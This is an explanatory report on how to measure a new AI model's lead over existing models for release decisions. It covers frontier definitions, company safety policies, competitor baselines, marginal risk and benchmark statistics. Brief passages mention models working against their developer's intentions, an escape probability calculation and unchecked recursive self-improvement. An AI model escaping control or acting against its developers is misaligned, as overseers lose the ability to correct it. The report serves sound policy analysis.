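# Measuring how far a new AI model exceeds existing models when deciding whether to release it

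## What it means for a model to be ahead of the frontier

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can answer questions, write software and do many other tasks because it was trained on a very large amount of text, images and code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers release new ones every few months. Before each release, someone has to decide how much testing the model needs and who may use it, and this is usually the developer, though governments sometimes have a say.

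One way to decide whether to release a new model is to compare it with existing models. If the new model is much more capable than anything people can already use, the developer tests it for longer, delays it or restricts who gets it. If it is about as capable as existing models, the developer releases it with fewer checks.

### Frontier models, benchmarks and leads

People in the field call the most capable models of the day frontier models, though they disagree about how near the top a model must be. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which AI companies signed, apply to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Our mission*, a statement by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund, includes any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model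 can trail the current leader and still qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art and counts systems (a model together with its tools) as well as models alone.

Under all these definitions, the frontier moves as the field advances, so a model can belong to it in January and drop out by the next spring without being changed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have sufficiently dangerous abilities. That definition involves no comparison with other models, so ten models could meet it at once, or none.

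For measuring a new model's lead, the frontier is the highest level of capability among a stated set of existing models at a stated date. Defining it as a group of good models is too loose for this purpose. The lead is the measured amount by which the new model exceeds that level, and the baseline is the existing model or models it is compared with. Readers learn little from an announced lead if the developer doesn't name the set and the date.

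Testers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench involves fixing real software problems. If the best existing model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and a new one solves 62, the new model has a lead of 22 points on that benchmark. That score doesn't establish a lead in anything else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) warns that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risks. The standard hacking exercises, for instance, cover a limited part of what a real attack involves. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. If he is right, a lead on benchmarks will tend to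 overstate a model's lead in other abilities.

### Forms of release

Release comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For decisions about a new model, four situations matter most:

- **Internal use:** only the developer's own staff and systems use the model.
- **Selected partners:** the developer gives access to a limited group, such as security firms or outside testers.
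- **General release:** anyone can use the model, typically through an app or a paid connection, while it runs on computers that the developer controls.
- **Downloadable weights:** the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training has produced and that make up the model, and anyone can run or modify a copy.

Ways of releasing a model differ in how many people can misuse it and in whether the developer can undo a mistake. A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, repair it or switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have copied. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that starting with a small group gives developers longer to look for faults, and that a fault they find late may have done less damage.

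Internal use also carries risks, however. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. Existing pre-deployment tests had not caught them. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored access to a limited group.

A model's lead also depends on how the developer releases it. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the best hosted model. Its lead over all existing models is zero, but its lead over other models that anyone can download and modify may be very large.

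### Absolute thresholds and frontier-relative rules

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that triggers requirements regardless of what other models can do. In March 2025, nine of the twelve safety policies that AI companies had published contained such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, a later model can reach the threshold even if earlier models already give the same help.

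Under a frontier-relative rule, the requirements for a model depend on its lead over the best existing model, so the rule can disagree with an absolute threshold. For example, a hypothetical model, Larch, solves 62 out of 100 hacking exercises, and the best existing model solves 40. One regulator has an absolute threshold of 80 exercises, so Larch passes. A second regulator requires extra testing for any model with a lead of more than 15 points, so Larch, with a lead of 22, has to undergo it. If Larch had solved 82 exercises when the best existing model solved 78, it would have crossed the first regulator's threshold, but the second would not have required extra testing because the lead was only four points.

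The two kinds of rule also differ in that a fixed threshold should cover more and more models as the field advances, while a moving one should keep covering only the few at the top. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts this pattern for thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. About 30 public models exceeded that figure in April 2025, and the paper forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, its median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year. Compute is only a rough guide to capability, but thresholds on test scores should follow the same pattern.

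A developer can use both. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers may decide in advance how large an improvement will trigger a fuller assessment, even if the model seems far from any dangerous level.

### Why existing models serve as the yardstick

The case for a frontier-relative rule rests on experience with models already in use. After millions of people have used a model for a year, some have tried to do harm with it, and at least some of the results are known. If a new model is no more capable, has the same safeguards and is released in the same way, it is unlikely to cause a kind of harm that the older model could not. The Frontier Model Forum describes two versions of this inference. A developer can show that the new model is less capable than one already judged safe without any safeguards, or that it is similar to one made safe by particular safeguards and will have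 the same ones. In both versions, the developer is estimating what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

There is no evidence to support the inference for a model well beyond the frontier, because nobody has seen how the world copes with such a model. Forecasting is a poor substitute for that evidence. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and adds that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the systems are. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly argues that models above the frontier are the most important ones for a regulator to cover because their dangerous abilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict.

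*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, draws a parallel with the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that have been manufactured in the United States. Any substance missing from the list counts as new, and a company needs permission before making it. The list separates familiar chemicals from unfamiliar ones, and some of the chemicals on it are dangerous. The paper suggests that a legal definition of frontier models could work the same way, with models leaving the category once regulators understand them. It acknowledges that such a definition would be hard to apply without some stand-in for "unknown". A model's measured lead over existing models could serve as that stand-in, and it is a more convincing measure of unfamiliarity than of danger.

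How much a year of public use proves about a model's safety is debatable, because harm may go unnoticed. A model released three weeks ago has barely been tested by use. OpenAI relies heavily on learning from models already in use, but it acknowledges in *How we think about safety and alignment* that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

A small lead therefore does not make a model safe. The baseline model may itself be doing damage. Or it may be just short of the point at which a novice could carry out a serious attack with its help, so that a few more benchmark points could matter a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about small benchmark gains near a threshold of concern. A series of small leads can also add up to a large advance without any one model standing out. And Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain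 kinds of data might be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general benchmarks.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm an open model will lead to, since users can download the model, train it further and weaken its protections. It accepts, however, that an open model adds little risk if it only reproduces what is already cheap and easy to get.

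A large lead does not necessarily make a model dangerous. The improvement may be in translation or geometry, or the developer may have safeguards that work. GPT-2, a text-writing model that beat previous records on several language benchmarks, is an early precedent for caution about a large lead. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It then released larger versions in stages. When OpenAI published the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though nobody can say how much of that was due to the staged release. To support publishing the full model, it also cited the model's small lead over the next size down, which was already public. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller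 model's.

### Three meanings of "much more capable"

A developer who calls a new model much more capable may mean that it scores higher on the same tasks, that it succeeds at tasks no earlier model could do, or that it arrived sooner than expected from the trend. A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, as Larch shows.

Larch solves 62 exercises and the best single existing model solves 40, so Larch is well ahead on scores. But existing models have different strengths. Suppose that together they have solved 65 of the exercises at least once, including every one that Larch solves. Larch then solves nothing new, though it combines abilities that were scattered across several models. That is a real change for a user who needs many steps in a row to go right, but a determined attacker with several models could already have used each ability separately. Suppose also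 that the best score had been rising by four points a month and that the last record was set six months ago. The trend would then predict a score of 64 now, which puts Larch slightly behind it.

Suppose a model solves 43 exercises, including three that no earlier model had solved. Its lead is three points, and no rule based only on scores would stop its release. Yet one of those three exercises might test a skill whose absence has so far kept amateurs from carrying out a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to assess qualitatively new abilities separately, even when the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. One example it gives is a new type of input that helps people with biological laboratory work. It also warns against treating every new ability as a threat, because basic computer use or the ability to handle longer documents may be commercially valuable but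 add little to what an attacker could already do.

A model can also be ahead of the frontier by arriving sooner than the trend predicts. A model that scores 52 one month after the record of 40 has a lead of 12 points, which is under the second regulator's limit, but it has made three months' worth of progress in one. This speed is little guide to the harm the model could do. It matters because other people use the trend to plan their defences, which are still unfinished when a model arrives early. Software companies use it to schedule security repairs, governments to schedule legislation, and a developer's own safety staff to schedule the tests they hope to have ready.

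A model that is only as capable as forecasters expected isn't necessarily safe either, because progress may be fast enough that it still far exceeds anything the public has used. Pachocki expects that, on the current path, the next few years will bring jumps in capability as large as the recent ones or larger.

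## What the comparison decides, and which existing models count

A new model's lead over existing models affects its release only if a rule attaches a consequence to that lead, such as more tests, a waiting period or permission to drop a safeguard. Whoever writes the rule must also name the existing models to compare against. That choice can matter more than any measurement, because a model with the same test scores can have a large lead over one set of models and none over another.

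### Rules that tighten when a model is ahead

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to quantify the comparison. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. If it was, they had to do the same assessment for the new model. If not, they could stop there unless the employee in charge of the policy decided otherwise.

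Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation in a training run with the efficiency of the training methods, so a developer that doubles both has quadrupled effective compute. Anthropic used time for the second criterion because it couldn't measure precisely how much these improvements added. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval from three months to six after finding that teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

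Neither figure appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as its latest version on 2 December. The company now has to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. It sets no fixed number for that judgement. The comparison used to determine how much testing a model got, and now it determines whether Anthropic publishes an extra document between its regular risk reports, which come out every three to six months.

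Anthropic has a similar duty for models that only its staff use. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks well beyond those of the models it has already analysed. The relevant risks are that the model works against its developer's intentions in a sensitive setting, or that it automates research. Because this test compares risks, a more capable model with better safeguards might not trigger it.

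Dropping the numbers had some justification, because effective compute describes what went into a model, and two models with the same amount of it can differ in the abilities that matter. But an outside critic could at least try to check a fourfold increase, and "significantly" is much harder to check. Both versions sensibly compare the new model with one that Anthropic has already assessed, which may be older than its latest model, so several small improvements in a row still count together.

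Another commitment in the current policy depends on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Anthropic would delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

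This commitment combines an absolute threshold with a frontier-relative rule, which has some odd results. If a competitor catches up, the duty to delay lapses, even though Anthropic's model is no less dangerous. Because the commitment requires clear evidence, the duty may also never begin if Anthropic is unsure whether it is ahead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

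### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next one

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes a different consequence for being ahead. One of its five principles for legislation on frontier AI is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

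The proposal restricts one kind of internal use and does not restrict general release. Amodei is trying to draw a line within a range of activities. At one end, AI companies have for years had their models do routine work, such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that let it happen would be acting dangerously.

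Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei may lengthen the period, and he considers even a limited delay enough to prevent a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days inadequate and objected that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues during a wait with the best model already in use.

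How often the 14-day wait applies depends on whose frontier a model has to advance. If it is Anthropic's own, almost every new top model from the company will trigger the wait. If it is the whole industry's, Anthropic could start using a new model immediately whenever a competitor already had a better one. The 60-to-90-day proposal sets a stricter test, because the new model's capabilities would have to be significantly greater. A law based on that proposal would need to specify how much greater they must be and which models to compare them with.

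Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has suggested a rule that depends only on how models rank, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in June. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier then couldn't advance, by definition, but a competitor could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would make it harder for one company to keep pulling away from the rest, which Howard also wanted. He doesn't favour slowing self-improvement, and offered the idea as a test of companies that say they do.

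### Rules that loosen when a model is not ahead

A comparison can also let a developer take fewer precautions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, reviewed AI companies' safety policies. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of the policies contained wording that could allow a competitor's model to affect how strictly the company treats its own.

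| Company and date of wording | What it compares its model or situation with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since removed) | A developer that has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer with a highly capable model and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on several conditions |
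| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | The recommended level of security may change |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model | The model may stay below the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including downloadable models | Microsoft may rate the model's dangerous abilities lower |
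| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The model may stay below a danger threshold |

Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is mild, and Amazon's doesn't name other AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about competitors directly, and only they gave reasons.

OpenAI's clause takes effect only if another developer has a model that reaches one of OpenAI's own absolute thresholds, "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards. To lower its own safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to back that up. If OpenAI can't find out enough about the other model, its safeguards stay as they are, whereas under Anthropic's commitment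 about being in the lead, uncertainty can lead to less caution.

Anthropic's clause goes back to 2023, when the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered its own safeguards in response, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

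The current policy drops that clause but gives the reasoning behind it a larger role. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. The current one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. If it ever justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models already impose a high risk, it must publish what it knows about those models and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument plays a major part, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, concluded that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments that a company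 won't keep.

The table shows the other five clauses as they stood in October 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so anyone relying on a clause will need the latest text. By the time of the GovAI brief, Google DeepMind had already removed a passage that made its adoption of its own safety protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

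The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to contain at least one relative test. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a developer to take open models into account when assessing security risks, but they find it less clear whether the same applies to safety risks. Treating the two differently makes sense. Security measures keep thieves from copying a model's weights, and a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download. Safety measures affect what a model does for its users, and the existence of a similar model elsewhere doesn't make those users any safer.

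President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei adds that it supports something like embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with the same kind of access as employees. None of these measures is itself a comparison between models.

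The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which could include such a comparison. Nolan reported in August that its text was confidential (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September, policy advocates were still asking the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether a model's lead over existing ones affects how the government reviews it.

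### One model against five baselines

Suppose a model called Rowan solves 60 out of 100 hacking exercises. Its developer's previous model solved 35. The best model the public can use belongs to a competitor and solves 58, while another competitor's unreleased model solves 71. The best downloadable model solves 44. Computer science students with a search engine and no AI solve 12 in the same time. A regulator requires extra testing for any lead of more than 15 points.

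| Baseline | Score | Rowan's lead | Extra testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | 35 | 25 | Yes |
| The best public model | 58 | 2 | No |
| The best model anywhere, released or not | 71 | −11 | No |
| The best downloadable model | 44 | 16 | Yes |
| People without AI | 12 | 48 | Yes |

Rowan is far ahead, roughly level or well behind, depending on the row, and every score in the table is correct.

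The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline because the developer has both models and can test them the same way. The comparison shows whether the developer's experience with the old model is still a good guide to the new one. It shows much less about what the release will change for everyone else. Rowan scores 25 points higher than its developer's previous model, a large improvement, but it only matches a competitor's model.

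Most arguments about misuse require comparing the new model with the best public model, since a release matters to an attacker only if it offers something new. Raw scores can be misleading here because they leave out safeguards. If the competitor's model refuses most requests for help with hacking, an attacker may get only 30 exercises' worth of help from it, even though it scored 58 in a test without refusals. Rowan would then offer that attacker twice as much help if its own safeguards were weak, although a regulator who compared only capabilities would see a lead of two points.

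The best downloadable model avoids much of this problem. Since users can strip out its protections, its score is close to what a capable attacker can already achieve. Rowan's 16-point lead over it is a reasonable estimate of what someone would gain by stealing Rowan's weights. The lead also suggests how much capability Rowan's safeguards have to protect until a better downloadable model comes out.

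Including unreleased models makes the comparison with the frontier most complete, but outsiders rarely know their scores. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 and was using the stronger one heavily inside the company. Anthropic called that model a "noticeable improvement", though a smaller one than the earlier Mythos Preview had been. A competitor's model released that month might have outscored every public model and still scored below Anthropic's internal one.

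Outside attackers can't use an unreleased model, so its existence isn't evidence that releasing Rowan would be harmless. But unreleased models are the right comparison for a waiting period on internal research, because they are already helping to build the next generation. Anyone who ignored them would misjudge how much a new model adds to that work.

By contrast, a baseline of people without AI doesn't change when competitors release new models. Rowan adds 48 exercises to what the students can do, and that figure stays the same whatever else is released. A limit on this lead is therefore an absolute threshold, since 15 points above a fixed score of 12 is always 27. In practice, the fixed baseline may include some AI. Anthropic's current threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.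 As with other absolute thresholds, more and more models will exceed the limit, and the regulator will then need another way to decide which ones deserve the most attention.

A rule needs a baseline that fits the harm it is meant to prevent, and a regulator may need more than one. The rule should also set the baseline before the developer tests the model, because the choice of baseline can change the result. Using different baselines, Rowan's developer could honestly report a 25-point improvement to its customers and a two-point improvement to the regulator.

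### The argument from equal models

If a model as capable as Rowan is already public, withholding Rowan may achieve very little, because a terrorist who can't use Rowan will use the other model. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave similar reasons for their clauses. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would add only a small risk. It now adds that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful developers lose their ability to do safety research.

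This is an argument about marginal risk. In symbols, if R(S) is the risk in a world where a set of models S is available, the marginal risk of a new model m is

R(S with m added) − R(S).

Developers have a practical reason to prefer marginal risk, since catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and nobody can estimate the total risk of one with much confidence. Williams and colleagues accept that a comparison can still be meaningful when the totals are uncertain. They consider marginal risk sensible in general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline.

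Comparing a new model with existing ones can miss risk when two companies release at the same time. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% if attackers have neither of two equal models and 4% if they have one or both. If one company releases first, its model adds three percentage points and the second company's model adds nothing. If both release on the same day, each can use the other's model as its baseline and correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two releases together add three percentage points.

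Meta's February 2025 policy has the same problem. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". If two equally capable models were available, neither would reach the threshold, because the other could be used instead.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some legal systems hold all of them liable anyway. A company that recognised a danger, put safeguards in place and then weakened them because a competitor had none might be in an especially weak legal position, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

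Even with only one competitor to consider, a company relying on the argument has to establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A developer that can't settle that question for its own model will struggle to settle it for a competitor's. Competitors also keep some of their safeguards secret, so their protections may look weaker than they are.

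Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For it to stay the same with deliberate misuse, attackers must know that the other model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely to hold because different models have different strengths. An attacker may also use the best-known model without realising that an obscure one is more dangerous, in which case weakening the best-known model's safeguards does harm.

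The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it. A second chatbot with the same fault reaches more people, so the first one already being on the market doesn't justify releasing the second. The same is true of the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If two equally capable models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

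One argument for releasing a new model is that it adds no risk if it is no more capable than an existing one. This argument works best when the existing model is downloadable, attackers already know what it can do, and the harm requires someone to intend it. Outside those conditions, equal capability is not enough to show that a release adds no risk.

### At least as safe as the existing system

Comparisons with existing systems are common in other industries. European transport regulators call one such comparison GAMAB, short for "globalement au moins aussi bon", French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that regulators who follow this principle accept a new system only if it is at least as safe as the best one already in service. If the best comparable railway has one serious accident in ten million journeys, a new one has to do at least as well.

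Under GAMAB, the safety of existing railways sets the minimum for a new one, so the standard rises as railways improve. An AI company that lowers its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker is using the comparison to justify less safety. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would hardly persuade its regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A version of GAMAB for AI would directly compare how dangerous models are with their safeguards in place. Rowan could solve two more exercises than the best public model and still pass if its safeguards more than made up for the difference, or solve two fewer and fail because it had hardly any safeguards. Comparing capabilities alone can't settle either case, but it is a reasonable way to decide which models need a closer look.

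Two differences limit the analogy. A new railway often replaces an old one and carries many of the same passengers. A new AI model usually joins the existing ones and may bring in millions of new users, so total harm could grow even if each model were as safe as the last. The principle also needs a comparable system already in service, which a model far beyond the frontier doesn't have.

Research on dangerous viruses is a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little risk, while work on a new virus could add a danger nobody faced before. But such laboratories operate under strict government oversight, as Williams and colleagues point out, and someone outside the laboratory can refuse permission.

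### How everyone's risk can rise together

If each company takes its competitors as the baseline, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. When one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, others may weaken theirs to keep up. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. Companies are tempted to weaken safeguards because they cost money and slow releases, although a reputation for safety can also attract customers.

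OpenAI's clause partly guards against this because it requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If every company followed the same condition, none could use the clause to let its safeguards fall below another's. They could all still end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the worst developer in the industry, provided that each had judged the extra risk too small to matter. One careless company without such a condition would be enough to start the process.

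The accepted level of risk can also rise without any company acting in bad faith. Suppose ten companies each make a change that adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, and each considers anything under one point acceptable. All ten pass their own test, but together they raise the yearly chance by five points. Each new baseline includes the earlier increases, so no company has to report the total. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

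Defenders of competitor baselines can fairly answer that a company acting alone can't prevent this. If the other nine go ahead, the tenth reduces the total by half a point by holding back, and may lose its influence over the rest. That is a good argument for binding all ten to the same rule, but a much weaker one for letting each company choose its own baseline, because all ten could use it to justify going ahead.

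Using a fixed baseline alongside the moving one would at least make the rise visible. Anthropic's current policy partly does this, since the company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other developers' models already do. A regulator could ask every developer to report a new model's lead over the best public model and its lead over a fixed point such as 2023. The first figure shows what the release changes, while the second keeps growing even if each step is small.

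## Comparing benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Once a developer has chosen a baseline model, the simplest way to measure a new model's lead is to give both models the same test and subtract the baseline's score from the new model's. But a five-point lead can mean very different things on different tests, and even at different points on the same test's scale.

### Why a percentage point has no fixed size

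A five-point lead on a benchmark means a larger proportional drop in mistakes when both scores are high. If a new model scores 55% and an older one scores 50%, the new model fails 45 questions out of 100 instead of 50, which is a tenth fewer mistakes. If the scores are 95% and 90%, the new model makes half as many mistakes, and someone who leaves it to work unattended will notice that improvement far more.

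Statisticians often use log-odds to put such leads on a fairer scale. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that scores 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and one that scores 95% has odds of 19 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction.

| Rise in score | Odds before and after | Rise in log-odds |
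|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 70% to 75% | 2.3 to 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 90% to 95% | 9 to 19 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 49 to 99 | 0.70 |

On this scale, the rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large as the rise from 50% to 55%. The rise from 98% to 99% is almost as large as the rise from 90% to 95%.

The calculation assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, but on many tests they can't. Someone who guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will get about 25%. If 4% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 96%. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI corrected for both problems on one benchmark. It subtracted the guessing rate from each score, then divided by the difference between the highest possible score and the guessing rate. On a four-option test without faulty questions, this method turns a score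 of 70% into 60%.

### How much of a lead could be chance

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions that its makers could have written. A model that would solve 70% of that larger pool probably won't solve exactly 350 of a particular 500. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The standard error is about two percentage points for one model's score on 500 questions. If two such models each take a different set of 500 questions, their errors combine, and the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about three points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so a four-point lead would have a margin of error of almost six points and could be due to chance alone.

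Testers normally give both models the same questions, though, and this removes much of the luck. If the sample happens to be easy, both scores go up and the difference hardly changes. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the lead. Suppose the existing model solves 350 questions out of 500 and the new one solves 370. Both solve 325 and both fail 105. The new model alone solves 45, and the old one alone solves 25. The lead is 20 questions, or four points, and its standard error is

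√((45 + 25) − (45 − 25)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.017

The 95% interval now runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points, so the new model is probably better. A reader who knew only the two overall scores would have to use the wider interval of about −1.6 to 9.6, so developers should publish results for each question, or at least the number of questions each model alone solved.

Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer than 500 questions. Rowan, the hypothetical model that solved 60 of 100 hacking exercises, led the best downloadable model by 16 points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of that lead is about seven points, so nobody could say with confidence that the lead exceeded the regulator's limit of 15.

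Even the question-by-question calculation can understate the uncertainty in a score. Ten questions about the same piece of software are less informative than ten unrelated ones, because a model that understands the software may get them all right. Models can also give different answers when testers repeat a question, so the score from a single run depends partly on chance.

### Saturated tests and leaked answers

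Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't help if they are all too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks become saturated within years or even months, meaning models score too high for the test to separate them. If the existing model scores 98% and the new one scores 99%, the test doesn't have enough hard questions to show whether the new one is slightly or vastly better.

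Log-odds don't solve this problem, because they enlarge small differences between scores near the top, including differences due to luck. On a 500-question test, a rise from 98% to 99% is five more correct answers. The log-odds rise by 0.70, but the standard error of that rise is about 0.55 if the tester has only the two total scores.

Benchmarks also fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of the scale. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

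Saturation is dangerous for a release rule because it makes a new model's large lead look small. The problem is getting worse in at least one important area, AI research. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for this work are getting harder to measure.

Leaked questions usually make a lead look too large. A model whose training data included a benchmark's questions and answers can reproduce some of the answers from memory. Suppose 50 of a test's 500 questions have leaked, and a model gets all of them right. If it would normally solve 70%, it gets 315 of the other 450, for a total of 365, or 73%. Its score has risen three points with no improvement in ability, and a longer test with the same share of leaked questions would inflate the score just as much.

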